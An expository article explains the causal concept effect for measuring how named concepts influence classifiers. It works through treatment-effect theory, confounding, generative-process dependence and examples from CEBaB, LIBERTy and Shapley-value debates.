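# The causal concept effect: measuring a concept's influence on a classifier as a treatment effect

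## Treatment effects and concepts: the background

The causal concept effect (CaCE) measures how much the output of a trained machine-learning model depends on some property of its input that a person can name, such as the presence of a car in a photograph or the tone of a written complaint. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) proposed it for image classifiers in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. In their approach, the property, or concept, corresponds to the drug in a medical trial, and the model's prediction corresponds to the patient's recovery. They describe the measure as an average treatment effect under another name, so most of its vocabulary comes from medical and social statistics.

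### Potential outcomes

In *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2020) start with a patient called Zeus, who receives a heart transplant and dies five days later. Suppose he would have been alive that day without the transplant. Most people would then agree that the transplant killed him. A second patient, Hera, also receives a transplant and survives, but she would have survived without it, so the transplant made no difference to her survival.

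Write C = 1 for a patient who gets the treatment and C = 0 for one who does not, and write Y = 1 for death and Y = 0 for survival. Each patient then has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the outcome under treatment, and Y(0), the outcome without it. The individual treatment effect for patient i is the difference between them:

Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

For Zeus this is 1 − 0 = 1, and for Hera it is 0 − 0 = 0. The definition assumes that the treatment has only one version. If Zeus would live with one surgeon but die with another, the effect of the transplant on him has no single value until we specify the surgeon.

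Doctors can never observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same patient. Zeus got the heart, so they observe Y(1), his death, but not Y(0). Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Treating the same person on one day and not on another avoids the problem only under strong conditions: the first treatment must have no lasting effect, and neither the person's untreated state nor their response to treatment may change in between.

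Averages are easier to get at. The average treatment effect is the mean of the individual effects over a population, and because a mean of differences equals a difference of means, it splits into two parts (E stands for the population average):

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Hernán and Robins give an invented table of both potential outcomes for twenty members of Zeus's family. If all twenty had transplants, ten would die. If none did, ten would die. The average effect is therefore zero, although the transplant decides the fate of twelve of them: it kills six and saves six. To look inside an average like this one, statisticians use the conditional average treatment effect, which is the same mean taken only over people who share some characteristic W, such as an age group:

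E[Y(1) − Y(0) | W = w]

Hospital records would hold only one outcome per person. Thirteen relatives received a heart and seven of them died (54%), while three of the seven who went without died (43%). The true average effect is zero, but someone comparing these rates would conclude that transplants raise the risk of death by 11 percentage points. The full table shows that without transplants, seven of the thirteen recipients would still have died. The recipients were already at higher risk, as one would expect if surgeons operate on the sickest patients. If a coin toss had decided who got a heart, high-risk and low-risk patients would have been spread evenly across both groups, apart from chance, and in a large enough population the difference in death rates would have been close to the true effect.

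### Structural causal models and the do-operator

Potential outcomes define an effect without describing the mechanism behind it. A structural causal model supplies the mechanism. It is a set of equations, one for each variable that the modeller wants to explain, and each equation gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and a noise term U that stands for everything left out. For a drug that patients may choose to take, with Z for the patient's sex, C for taking the drug and Y now for recovery, the model could be:

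Z = f_Z(U_Z)

C = f_C(Z, U_C)

Y = f_Y(C, Z, U_Y)

The equals sign here works like an assignment in a computer program. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009), a survey of the field, illustrates this with a disease x and a symptom y, where y = βx + u. The equation can be rearranged to solve for x, but it has causal meaning only from x to y, because relieving the symptom does not cure the disease. A graph shows this direction with arrows from each variable to the variables whose equations contain it. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because it means that one variable has no direct influence on another.

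An intervention changes the model in one place. The do-operator, written do(C = 1), deletes the equation for C, puts the constant 1 in its place and leaves the other equations and the noise as they were. E[Y | do(C = 1)] is the average outcome in the altered model, that is, the average if everyone took the drug. It is the same quantity as E[Y(1)], so the average treatment effect can also take the form

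E[Y | do(C = 1)] − E[Y | do(C = 0)]

The ordinary conditional average, E[Y | C = 1], is the average among people who happened to take the drug, whatever their reasons. It involves no change to the model. The textbook *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) uses the old example of ice cream and violent crime. Both are more common in hot weather, so the conditional average of crime rises with ice cream sales. Shutting every ice cream shop would not change crime, because the intervention cuts the link between temperature and sales.

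The two averages do sometimes agree, and Pearl derives when. Suppose that Y depends only on C and on the noise U_Y, and that U_Y is independent of C. Then

E[Y | C = c] = E[f_Y(c, U_Y) | C = c] = E[f_Y(c, U_Y)] = E[Y | do(C = c)]

The middle step drops the condition "C = c", which is valid only if knowing C gives no information about the other influences on Y. Assigning C by coin toss guarantees this, but there is no such guarantee when patients choose their own treatment or when cars and bicycles tend to appear together in photographs.

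### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Whether a third variable spoils a comparison depends on where it sits in the graph. A confounder influences both the treatment and, by another path, the outcome:

C ← Z → Y

There may be an arrow from C to Y as well, and its strength is what the investigator wants to know. Pearl and colleagues illustrate confounding with invented data on 700 patients, half of whom chose to take a new drug:

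| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Women | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

The drug appears to help men and help women but harm people overall, a pattern that statisticians call Simpson's paradox. In this example, women recover less often with or without the drug and are also much more likely to take it, so sex is a confounder. Men make up 25% of the drug takers and 77% of the others, so the bottom row mostly compares women who took the drug with men who did not.

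The remedy is to compare like with like and then average the results using the make-up of the whole population. In words: for each value of Z, take the average outcome among people with C = c and that value of Z, weight it by the share of the whole population that has the value, and add up. In symbols, this is the back-door adjustment formula:

E[Y | do(C = c)] = Σ_z E[Y | C = c, Z = z] · P(Z = z)

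The unadjusted average E[Y | C = c] has the same form, except that its weights are P(Z = z | C = c), the shares among those who received treatment c. The adjustment formula is valid because the intervention changes neither the distribution of Z nor the way Y responds to C and Z. Men are 51% of the 700 patients. With everyone on the drug, the recovery rate would be 0.93 × 0.51 + 0.73 × 0.49 = 0.832, and with nobody on it, 0.87 × 0.51 + 0.69 × 0.49 = 0.782. The average effect is a gain of 5 percentage points, whereas the raw comparison showed a loss of about the same size. The conditional effects are gains of 6 points for men and 4 for women.

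A mediator lies on the route from treatment to outcome:

C → M → Y

For this case the textbook keeps the same counts but changes the story. The drug now works by lowering blood pressure but is also somewhat toxic, and the two rows of the table are patients with low and high blood pressure after treatment. The textbook also swaps the drug and no-drug columns, so 83% of the drug takers recover overall against 78% of the rest, while within each blood-pressure group the drug takers do worse. The overall figures are the right ones here, because comparing patients with equal blood pressure leaves out the benefit of lowering it and shows only the toxicity.

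The arithmetic is the same in both stories, but the correct analyses are opposite, so the counts alone cannot show which one to use. To choose, we have to know that a drug can change a patient's blood pressure but not their sex. Pearl generalizes this into the rule that every causal conclusion depends on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test.

A collider is a common effect of two variables:

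C → S ← Y

Colliders create misleading associations only when someone holds them fixed. For example, suppose a bell rings whenever at least one of two independent, fair coins lands heads. Among the tosses where the bell rang, the first coin shows heads two times in three. That probability falls to one in two if the second coin is also heads, and rises to certainty if the second is tails. Selecting on the bell has made the coins associated, though neither influences the other. A dataset can have such a selection built in. If a college gives scholarships for either musical talent or high grades, the scholarship holders without musical talent will tend to have excellent grades, even if the two traits are unrelated among applicants.

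The back-door criterion combines these cases into a test for choosing an adjustment set, the variables that the comparison holds fixed. *The Effects of Interventions*, the chapter on adjustment in the textbook by Pearl and colleagues, gives two conditions. The set must contain nothing that the treatment affects, and it must block every path between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment. Holding fixed a confounder or an intermediate variable on such a path blocks it. A collider already blocks the path unless the set contains the collider or one of its effects.

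The test can sometimes be met without measuring the common cause. Suppose social class influences both whether people take a drug and how much they weigh, and weight influences recovery. Even if nobody recorded social class, adjusting for weight is enough, because the only back-door path runs through it. In potential-outcome language, the corresponding assumption is ignorability. The formula also requires overlap, which means that every group must be able to contain both treated and untreated cases.

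### Concepts, classifiers and explanations

When a model is under study, the treatment is a concept, meaning a property of the input that people can name and label. Goyal and colleagues contrast concepts with low-level features such as single pixels, and give examples ranging from objects like cars to more abstract properties like night-time. In text, the words may only imply a concept. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a set of test data for explanation methods, includes the gender and work experience of job applicants among its concepts. Concepts can also affect one another. In the *LIBERTy* CV data, gender influences an applicant's quality label only through mediators such as education and work experience.

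People can label examples for a concept by sorting them into those that show it and those that do not. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) reviews methods that usually start this way. A second model can also learn to predict the labels, but it adds its own mistakes. Researchers who generate the inputs already know the concept values because they chose or sampled them.

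The case for explaining models through concepts rests partly on how people think. Yeh and colleagues describe an experiment in which 50 online participants had to work out whether an image classifier relied on the object in a picture or on a caption printed beneath it. With maps of the important pixels, 52% answered correctly, about what guessing would achieve, but with scores for the two concepts they were almost always right. Pixel maps failed even though the task had only two possible answers and two models. That simplicity also means the result provides little evidence about harder cases.

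A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns a vector of K scores, one for each class. The scores are often probabilities that add up to one. Because the outcome is a vector, so is any effect on it. If a change to a CV raises the probability of "outstanding" by 0.10, the probabilities of "weak" and "qualified" must fall by a total of 0.10. In one respect, a classifier is much easier to study than a patient. We can run a fixed model on two images and compare the scores, whereas Zeus cannot live through the same week twice. But we don't have the second image, which would show the same street at the same moment without the car.

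A local explanation concerns a single prediction, such as why the model rated a particular applicant as weak. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over a population of inputs, which is an entire class for Goyal and colleagues and the whole data distribution for Toker and colleagues. Toker and colleagues check local explanations against individual effects and global ones against average effects, so the difficulty with Zeus's family arises here too. A concept that raises the score for half of the inputs and lowers it by as much for the other half has an average effect of zero. A global explanation based on that average would miss the concept's influence, while local explanations would show it in every prediction.

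Goyal and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on photographs in which cars and bicycles occur together with a correlation of 0.8. In their example, editing the cars out of a photograph hardly changes the classifier's "bicycle" score, but a method based only on correlations may still indicate that cars influence the "bicycle" label. Deciding whether to trust the classifier on a street without cars requires knowing the causal effect of removing the cars on its prediction.

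## The definition of the causal concept effect

To define the effect of removing the cars, Goyal and colleagues start with a model of where photographs come from. Objects, background, light, camera angle and the camera's own processing all shape the pixels. Write C for the concept under study and C₁, …, Cₘ for the other concepts. The model has four steps:

1. Draw values for all the concepts together from a joint distribution h. Because the draw is joint, cars and bicycles can tend to appear together, as they do in real streets.
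2. Overwrite the value of C with a chosen value c and keep the other values as drawn.
3. Pass the concept values to a generative process g, along with a noise term U for everything the concepts leave open. The process produces an image, x = g(c, C₁, …, Cₘ, U).
4. Run the classifier on the image to get f(x).

The average output over many such draws is E[f(x) | do(C = c)]. For a concept that is either present or absent, the causal concept effect is the difference between two of these averages:

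CaCE(C, f) = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

Step 2 is the intervention. It assumes that C can change on its own, although in some settings other concepts would respond.

Goyal and colleagues draw the model as a graph. A dashed arrow between the concepts means that they may share unlisted causes. Thin arrows from each concept to the image stand for g, and a thick arrow from the image to the output stands for f. No arrow leads directly from a concept to the output, because the classifier receives only pixels. We know only the thick arrow exactly, because we have the trained classifier and can run it on any image. We usually have no such access to the process by which a street, a lens and a sensor turn a car into pixels, or to why cars and bicycles appear together.

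Yeh and colleagues compare CaCE to leave-one-out explanations, which remove one input feature and record how the output changes. Removing a pixel only requires replacing its value, but removing a car requires some version of g to fill in what was behind it.

### The bicycle and car example

Suppose that half of a set of photographs contain a bicycle. Cars appear in 90% of the photographs with bicycles and in 10% of those without. Write B = 1 for a bicycle and C = 1 for a car. Each is present half the time, so each has a variance of 0.25. Their covariance is 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20, and the correlation is 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8, as in the case that Goyal and colleagues imagine. Let the model's "bicycle" score for the resulting image be

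f = 0.05 + 0.85 B + 0.05 C

The table gives the score for each kind of photograph and its share of the total before and after each intervention.

| Bicycle | Car | Score | Share as drawn | Share under do(C = 1) | Share under do(C = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.95 | 45% | 50% | 0% |
| Yes | No | 0.90 | 5% | 0% | 50% |
| No | Yes | 0.10 | 5% | 50% | 0% |
| No | No | 0.05 | 45% | 0% | 50% |

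With a car in every photograph, the average score is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.525. With no cars, it is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475. The causal concept effect of cars is therefore 0.05, whereas comparing the average scores of photographs with and without cars would give 0.73. The same calculation for bicycles gives an effect of 0.85.

### Dependence on the generative process

The formula for the score in this example combines f with g because it gives the score of the image that g makes from B and C. A different g can change the effect even if the classifier stays the same.

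Goyal and colleagues mention several ways of adding an object to a picture, from pasting in a cropped image to using a generative model. A real car casts a shadow and stands on the road at a plausible size, and the photographer may have stepped back to fit it in. A pasted car may have hard edges, float above the road or cover something important. Suppose the pasted car hides the bicycle in one bicycle photograph out of five. Those photographs now score 0.10 instead of 0.95, and the average score with cars becomes 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10) + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.44. The average without cars is still 0.475, so the effect is −0.035 instead of 0.05.

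Both numbers are correct, but they apply to different questions. Predicting how the classifier will behave on a street with more traffic requires the natural process, so the comparison should use photographs in which cars really occur, balanced so that bicycles are equally common with and without cars. The pasting process is the one to use if the concern is doctored images.

Image models react to the way an object gets into a picture. *The Elephant in the Room* (2018) describes tests in which researchers copied an object to another place in the same image and ran an object detector on the result. The detector labelled a cow's foot as a remote control when the foot was near a television, and the bottom of a partly hidden plant as a handbag or a cup when a person's hand was nearby. Models can also learn to detect the traces that pasting leaves. According to *On the Importance of Visual Context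 for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding* (2018), the main difficulty in training a detector on pasted objects is to stop it from detecting the blending artefacts instead of the objects. This matters most when the classifier under study was trained on pasted images.

For text, g is often a person or a language model instructed to rewrite a passage. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) estimate the effects of attributes such as helpfulness on reward models, which score the responses of language models. They point out that "be more helpful" and "be more helpful, providing additional relevant information or clarification" are different instructions, and that changing the instruction changes the attribute it modifies. This is the same problem as in the example of Zeus's two surgeons.

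*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) lists the generative process as an argument of CaCE, which makes CaCE's dependence on that process explicit. For its dataset, crowdworkers edited real restaurant reviews to show what the diner would have written if, say, the food had been bad. Toker and colleagues instead specify the whole process. They write equations for the concepts and have GPT-4o generate a text from the resulting values, a fictional persona and a template. They then change a concept and generate the text again with the same persona and template.

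The choice between these two processes may affect which explanation methods score well. When human edits of restaurant reviews were the standard, asking a language model to edit the text gave better explanations than retrieving similar texts from a collection. On the data of Toker and colleagues, the best retrieval method did better, with an average error of 0.34 compared with 0.55 for editing. They think editing did well on the restaurant reviews because people and language models both make small edits, so the method's edits resembled the standard. However, the newer texts are also longer and involve more concepts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of g.

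The definition also applies to other kinds of data. *TimeSAE* (2026) uses it for time-series models, generating approximate counterfactuals with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each series by a few active features.

### Interventions inside the model

Some researchers intervene on a concept without producing a new input. This is possible in a concept bottleneck model, which first estimates concept values from the input and then computes its output from those estimates. Yeh and colleagues distinguish the two approaches by their graphs, which are concept → input → output for CaCE and input → concept → output for the bottleneck.

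*TRACE* (2026) is a bottleneck model for assessing from brain scans how a tumour is responding to treatment. The effects reported for it under the name CaCE measure how its output changes when a concept in the bottleneck goes from a low value to a high one. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) edit vectors that represent concepts inside a network. They state that their effects hold within that architecture and are not claims about how inputs affect outputs.

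Changing a model's internal estimate of a concept can have a very different effect from changing the concept itself in the scene. Suppose a bottleneck model relies heavily on its internal estimate of "car" but fails to detect cars at night. Changing the estimate by hand would have a large effect on the output, while adding a real car to a night-time street would have almost none.

### Concepts with more than two values

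A restaurant review in *CEBaB* can be positive or negative about the food, or it can leave the food out. With three values there is no single contrast between present and absent, so the analyst has to choose a reference value. The pairwise version of CaCE names both ends of the change:

CaCE(c → c′, f) = E[f(x) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(x) | do(C = c)]

Abraham and colleagues give a toy example in which readers rate a review at four stars if it praises the lobster, two if it calls the lobster terrible, and three if it doesn't mention the lobster. These are human ratings, not a model's outputs, but they show why the reference matters. Praising the lobster raises the rating by two stars compared with criticizing it, but by only one star compared with not mentioning it.

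Goyal and colleagues also give a version that compares one value with all the others. For a concept with N possible values, it adds up the N − 1 differences and divides by N:

(1/N) Σ_{c′ ≠ c} ( E[f(x) | do(C = c)] − E[f(x) | do(C = c′)] )

The sum has N − 1 terms but is divided by N. The missing term, c compared with itself, would be zero, so the result is the average output at c minus the unweighted average over all N values, including c. This is (N − 1)/N times the difference between the average output at c and the average over the other values. For a concept with two values, the factor is one half, so the car effect of 0.05 would become 0.025. For ten values, the effect is only 10% smaller.

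*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) studies whether language models explain their own answers faithfully. It divides by the number of alternatives instead, and its reference is the concept's value in the original question. It sometimes removes the information rather than replacing that value.

To get one score for a whole concept, Abraham and colleagues take the absolute value of the effect for each pair of values, then average over all pairs. Without the absolute value, the effects would cancel, because changing c to c′ has the opposite effect of changing c′ to c. The score measures how much a concept matters but not in which direction.

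Measuring the effect of a concept on a continuous scale requires choosing a low and a high value to compare. *TRACE* has eighteen concepts. The largest effect, 0.195, is for the percentage change in the part of the tumour that does not light up under contrast dye, while the effect for the time between scans is 0.069. A concept can rank higher simply because its low and high values are further apart.

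### The scale of the output

The car effect of 0.05 is a change in probability. Many classifiers first compute a logit, or log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and then convert it to a probability. Raising the probability from 0.90 to 0.95 or from 0.05 to 0.10 increases the logit by 0.75, so the average effect on the logit scale is 0.75. If we record only the predicted class, with a cut-off at 0.5, the effect is zero because adding a car never moves the probability across the cut-off.

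For ten-class models, Goyal and colleagues summarise the vector of effects by the mean absolute change, which cannot exceed 0.2. To see why, let p and q be the two lists of probabilities. Each adds up to 1, and no single change |pₖ − qₖ| can be larger than pₖ + qₖ, so

(1/10) Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ| ≤ (1/10) (Σₖ pₖ + Σₖ qₖ) = 2/10 = 0.2

The maximum occurs when the model is certain of one class before the intervention and certain of another one afterwards. An effect of 0.1 on this scale is therefore half of what is possible, though it may look small. Other researchers use summaries with different limits:

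| Summary of the change | Example of use | Maximum with ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute change | Goyal and colleagues | 0.2 |
| Total variation (half the sum of absolute changes) | *TRACE* | 1 |
| Sum of absolute changes | Toker and colleagues | 2 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | Matton and colleagues | None |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of log(p/q), weighted by p, where p is the distribution after the change and q the one before. Matton and colleagues give an example in which GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job and chose candidate A, a man, 26% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders, it chose candidate A 70% of the time. The change in probability is 0.44 and the divergence is 0.42 (with natural logarithms). The two numbers are close only by coincidence, and the divergence does not show which candidate became more likely to be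 chosen.

The result also depends on whether we take absolute values before or after averaging over inputs. Toker and colleagues average first when they rank concepts by overall importance, so opposite effects on different texts cancel. To measure how sensitive a model is to a concept, they prevent this cancellation by taking the absolute value for each text before averaging. On this sensitivity measure, gender scores 1.314, about two-thirds of the maximum, for a small language model that they trained to predict violence against nurses.

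### The population

Goyal and colleagues let the analyst average over any distribution of images, not only the one the classifier was trained on. To explain a classifier's mistakes, for example, we could average only over the images it misclassifies.

In the bicycle example this choice makes no difference, because a car adds 0.05 to the classifier's output for every photograph. Suppose instead that a car adds 0.10 when there is a bicycle and nothing when there isn't. The average effect over all the photographs is still 0.05. Among photographs that already contain cars, 90% have bicycles, so the average effect there is 0.09. Among photographs without cars it is 0.01.

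Statisticians call these last two averages the effect on the treated and the effect on the untreated. Reber and colleagues estimate both, and the overall average, for reward models and find that the three can differ substantially. In the altered example, the relevant effect is 0.09 for editing cars out of the photographs that have them and 0.01 for adding cars to the others.

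## Effects on the model and effects in the world

A concept can change a model's prediction, and it can also change the outcome that people want the model to predict. If Y is the true outcome, the two effects are:

Effect on the model: E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

Effect in the world: E[Y | do(C = 1)] − E[Y | do(C = 0)]

Both lines use the same intervention and differ only in the outcome. The effect on the model is the causal concept effect, while the effect in the world is an ordinary treatment effect, which would exist even if nobody had trained a model.

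### A shortcut and an ignored cause

Suppose a wholesaler trains a classifier to predict from photographs whether a crate of apples will spoil within a week. Bruised crates spoil 80% of the time and sound ones 20% of the time. Half of the crates come from an orchard with careless pickers, and these crates carry a blue sticker. In that orchard 90% of the crates are bruised, compared with 10% elsewhere. The classifier's score depends only on the sticker and is 0.74 for crates that have one and 0.26 for the rest.

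| Change | Effect on the classifier's score | Effect on the share of crates that spoil |
|---|---|---|
| Bruising the apples | 0 | 0.60 |
| Adding a blue sticker | 0.48 | 0 |

The classifier ignores bruises, the real cause of spoilage, and relies entirely on stickers, which are harmless, but ordinary tests would not reveal this. Its scores match the true spoilage rates; for crates with stickers, the rate is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. With a cut-off at 0.5, it is right 74% of the time, compared with 80% for a classifier that used only the bruises. Its predictions would become unreliable if the orchard changed its stickers or its pickers.

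A mismatch between the two effects is not always a fault. In one of the *LIBERTy* datasets, models diagnose migraine, sinusitis or influenza from posts on a medical forum. The disease causes the symptoms, so making a patient sensitive to light would not give them a migraine. The symptom's effect on the disease in the world is zero, but a good diagnostic model should still respond to it. Toker and colleagues found that changing this symptom moved GPT-4o's output by 0.88 on average, on a scale from 0 to 2.

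### Restaurant reviews with two outcomes

To measure both effects, researchers need pairs of inputs that differ in one concept and the true outcome for each input, which *CEBaB* provides. Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 OpenTable reviews of 1,084 restaurants. Crowdworkers edited these reviews, each time making one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or unmentioned, which expanded the collection to 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled the aspects in each text, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the editor's goal. Raters agreed less about the stars, but at least three of the five chose the same rating for 88% of the texts.

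Two texts form an edit pair if they come from the same original and differ in the label of only one aspect. The difference between their star ratings estimates the effect in the world, and the difference between a classifier's predictions for them gives the effect on the model. The raters read the reviews but never ate the meals, so the effect in the world here means only how a description of better food changes readers' ratings.

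The classifier was BERT, an early language model that Abraham and colleagues trained further to predict star ratings. The table compares the average effects on BERT and on the raters when an aspect goes from negative to positive. The "direct" columns use pairs of texts, one negative and one positive. The "two steps" columns add two published effects, the one from negative to unmentioned and the one from unmentioned to positive.

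| Aspect | Raters, direct | BERT, direct | Raters, two steps | BERT, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 | 2.39 | 1.82 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 | 1.44 | 1.34 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 | 1.41 | 1.29 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

Abraham and colleagues describe the two sets of effects as well aligned and conclude that BERT has captured the real-world effects. The aspects rank in the same order in the direct columns, and the figures for food and noise nearly match. But BERT's effect is 45% larger than the raters' for service and 37% larger for ambiance. The standard deviation over five training runs was at most 0.04, so chance differences between runs are too small to explain these gaps.

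BERT may overreact to service and ambiance, but its gap from the raters could also arise because the averages cover different reviews. If a review exists in all three versions, the changes from negative to unmentioned and from unmentioned to positive must add up exactly to the direct change from negative to positive. BERT's averages add up to within 0.08 stars, while the raters' averages are off by between 0.23 and 0.55. A mismatch is possible only if the averages cover different reviews, and the number of pairs does vary. Food, for example, has 898 negative–positive pairs but 1,316 negative–unmentioned pairs. In the two-step columns, the gap between BERT and the raters almost disappears for service, and a large one appears for food.

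The data splits also complicate the comparison. The raters' averages pool the training, development and test data. Abraham and colleagues do not name the split behind BERT's averages, but they tested explanation methods on the test set, so they probably used it here too. If the raters failed to reach a majority on any version of a review, all of its versions went into the training data, so a test-set average would leave out the reviews that divided raters. Computing both effects on the same test pairs would show how much of the gap is due to BERT.

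The edits are also noisy. In 176 cases, two workers independently made the same kind of edit to the same review. The ratings of the two resulting texts usually differed by no more than one star, but one star is about as large as the average effect of service on the raters. This noise matters less when estimating an average over hundreds of pairs than when estimating the effect on a single review.

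### Effects written into the data

In *LIBERTy*, Toker and colleagues don't have to estimate the effects in the world from ratings, because they write the equations that produce the outcome. Besides the medical posts, they created interviews with nurses, from which models predict workplace violence, and personal statements from job applicants, from which models predict the applicant's quality. In the job data, the equations for education and quality are:

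education = 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise

quality = 0.3 × (education + volunteering + certificates + experience) + noise

Each result is rounded to the nearest permitted value, and the categories have number codes. For example, a Hispanic woman aged 33 to 44 has codes 1, 1 and 0 for race, age and gender. If her noise term for education is 0.35, her education is 0.4 × 2 + 0.35 = 1.15, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. If she also has 6 to 10 years of experience (code 1), no volunteering, no certificates and a noise term of −0.2 for quality, her quality is 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.4, which rounds to 0, "not recommended".

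To find out what would have happened if she had been a man, we keep all the noise terms, set gender to 1 and solve the equations again. Education becomes 1.55, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. With average noise in the remaining equations, the other concepts stay the same, so quality becomes 0.3 × 3 − 0.2 = 0.7. That rounds to 1, "potential hire". Because we kept the noise terms, we are comparing two versions of one applicant instead of two different people.

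GPT-4o receives the concept values, but not the equations, when it writes the statement for each version. Toker and colleagues set its temperature to zero because random word choices could make the two statements differ in ways unrelated to gender. Human annotators found 94% of the intended concept values in the texts across the three datasets, but only 85% in the job statements, and a model can't respond to a value that is missing from the text.

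US labour statistics inspired the job data, and a study of nurses in Minnesota inspired the violence data, but Toker and colleagues do not claim that their equations describe society accurately or measure real discrimination or danger. Because their world is invented, they can calculate the true effects by simulation.

They trained three smaller models, DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen 2.5, on these texts. They also gave the task to two general language models from 2024, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, without training them on the data. The table shows the average size of the change when each concept in the violence data changes, again on the scale from 0 to 2. The bottom row shows the average distance from the true effect.

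| Concept | True effect | Qwen 2.5 | DeBERTa | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1.27 | 1.31 | 1.19 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Department | 1.23 | 1.31 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.23 |
| Age | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Years as a nurse | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Licence | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Seniority | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Race | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
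| *Average distance* | | *0.10* | *0.23* | *0.37* | *0.62* |

A model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it has learned the right effects. Qwen follows the true effects closely, while DeBERTa predicts the outcome just as accurately (74% against 73%) but responds only half as much as it should to the nurse's department. Toker and colleagues conclude that Qwen reflects the causal structure best among the trained models. This holds for the violence data, but in the job data DeBERTa is closer, with an average distance of 0.18 compared with Qwen's 0.22. T5 is the most accurate of the three on the job data, at 70%, yet it has the largest average distance, 0.28.

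Toker and colleagues also report that the two general models respond weakly to race, gender and age, and they suggest that developers trained the models to do so. The full results only partly support this explanation. In the violence data, GPT-4o's response to race is larger than the true effect and larger than that of any trained model. GPT-4o also under-responds to several concepts unrelated to demographics. In the job data, its response to education is 0.68, half the true effect of 1.36, and its response to certificates is 0.23, compared with a true effect of 0.60. Llama responds about equally to every concept in the violence data.

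A simpler explanation is that the general models had no chance to learn these invented equations. GPT-4o comes close to the true effect for a nurse's department and for an applicant's work experience, where common knowledge may be enough to estimate it. Toker and colleagues say that comparisons with the true effects make sense only for models trained on the data.

A low score for gender is also hard to interpret on its own. When the applicant in the example becomes a man, he also gains a master's degree, so a model that did not use gender could still change its prediction.

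### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers who explain predictions with Shapley values have argued about a related choice. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In machine learning, they give each of the model's inputs a share of the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. The method reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much the expected prediction changes at each step, and averages each input's contribution over every possible order.

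The disagreement is about how to fill in the inputs that the method has not yet revealed. The observational version draws them from cases that share the revealed values. The interventional version draws them from the whole population, whatever the revealed values are. In symbols, with S for the set of revealed inputs:

Observational: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Interventional: v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

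Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend the interventional version with a small example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. A model takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, but returns only the first, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, both inputs are 1 half the time and both are 0 otherwise, so the average prediction is 0.5. When both inputs are 1, the prediction is 1, which leaves a difference of 0.5 from the average to divide between the two inputs.

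In the observational version, revealing x₂ = 1 before x₁ raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 1, because x₁ must then also be 1. Revealing it after x₁ changes nothing. The average is (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25, so x₂ gets half of the credit even though the model doesn't use it. In the interventional version, revealing x₂ never changes the expected prediction, so x₁ gets the full 0.5.

Janzing and colleagues argue that the task is to explain a technical system whose inputs cause its output. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into the computer. We can change one number without changing the others, even if the real features always go together. A practical advantage is that we don't need to know how the real features affect one another.

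One objection to the interventional version is that it runs the model on inputs that never occur. In the example, it needs the prediction for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland raised this objection in the context of risk management, warning that the interventional version can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated inputs. A second model that returned x₂ instead of x₁ would give the same prediction for every case in the data, yet the interventional version would assign all the credit to x₂ instead of x₁. That difference matters only if the correlation might break, as it would if the apple orchard changed its stickers.

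Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and observational Shapley values depends on the use, and they support each option with an experiment. To test which version better explains the model, they trained a model to predict defaults on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with the population average. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, because the observational ranking sometimes led them to change features that the model barely used.

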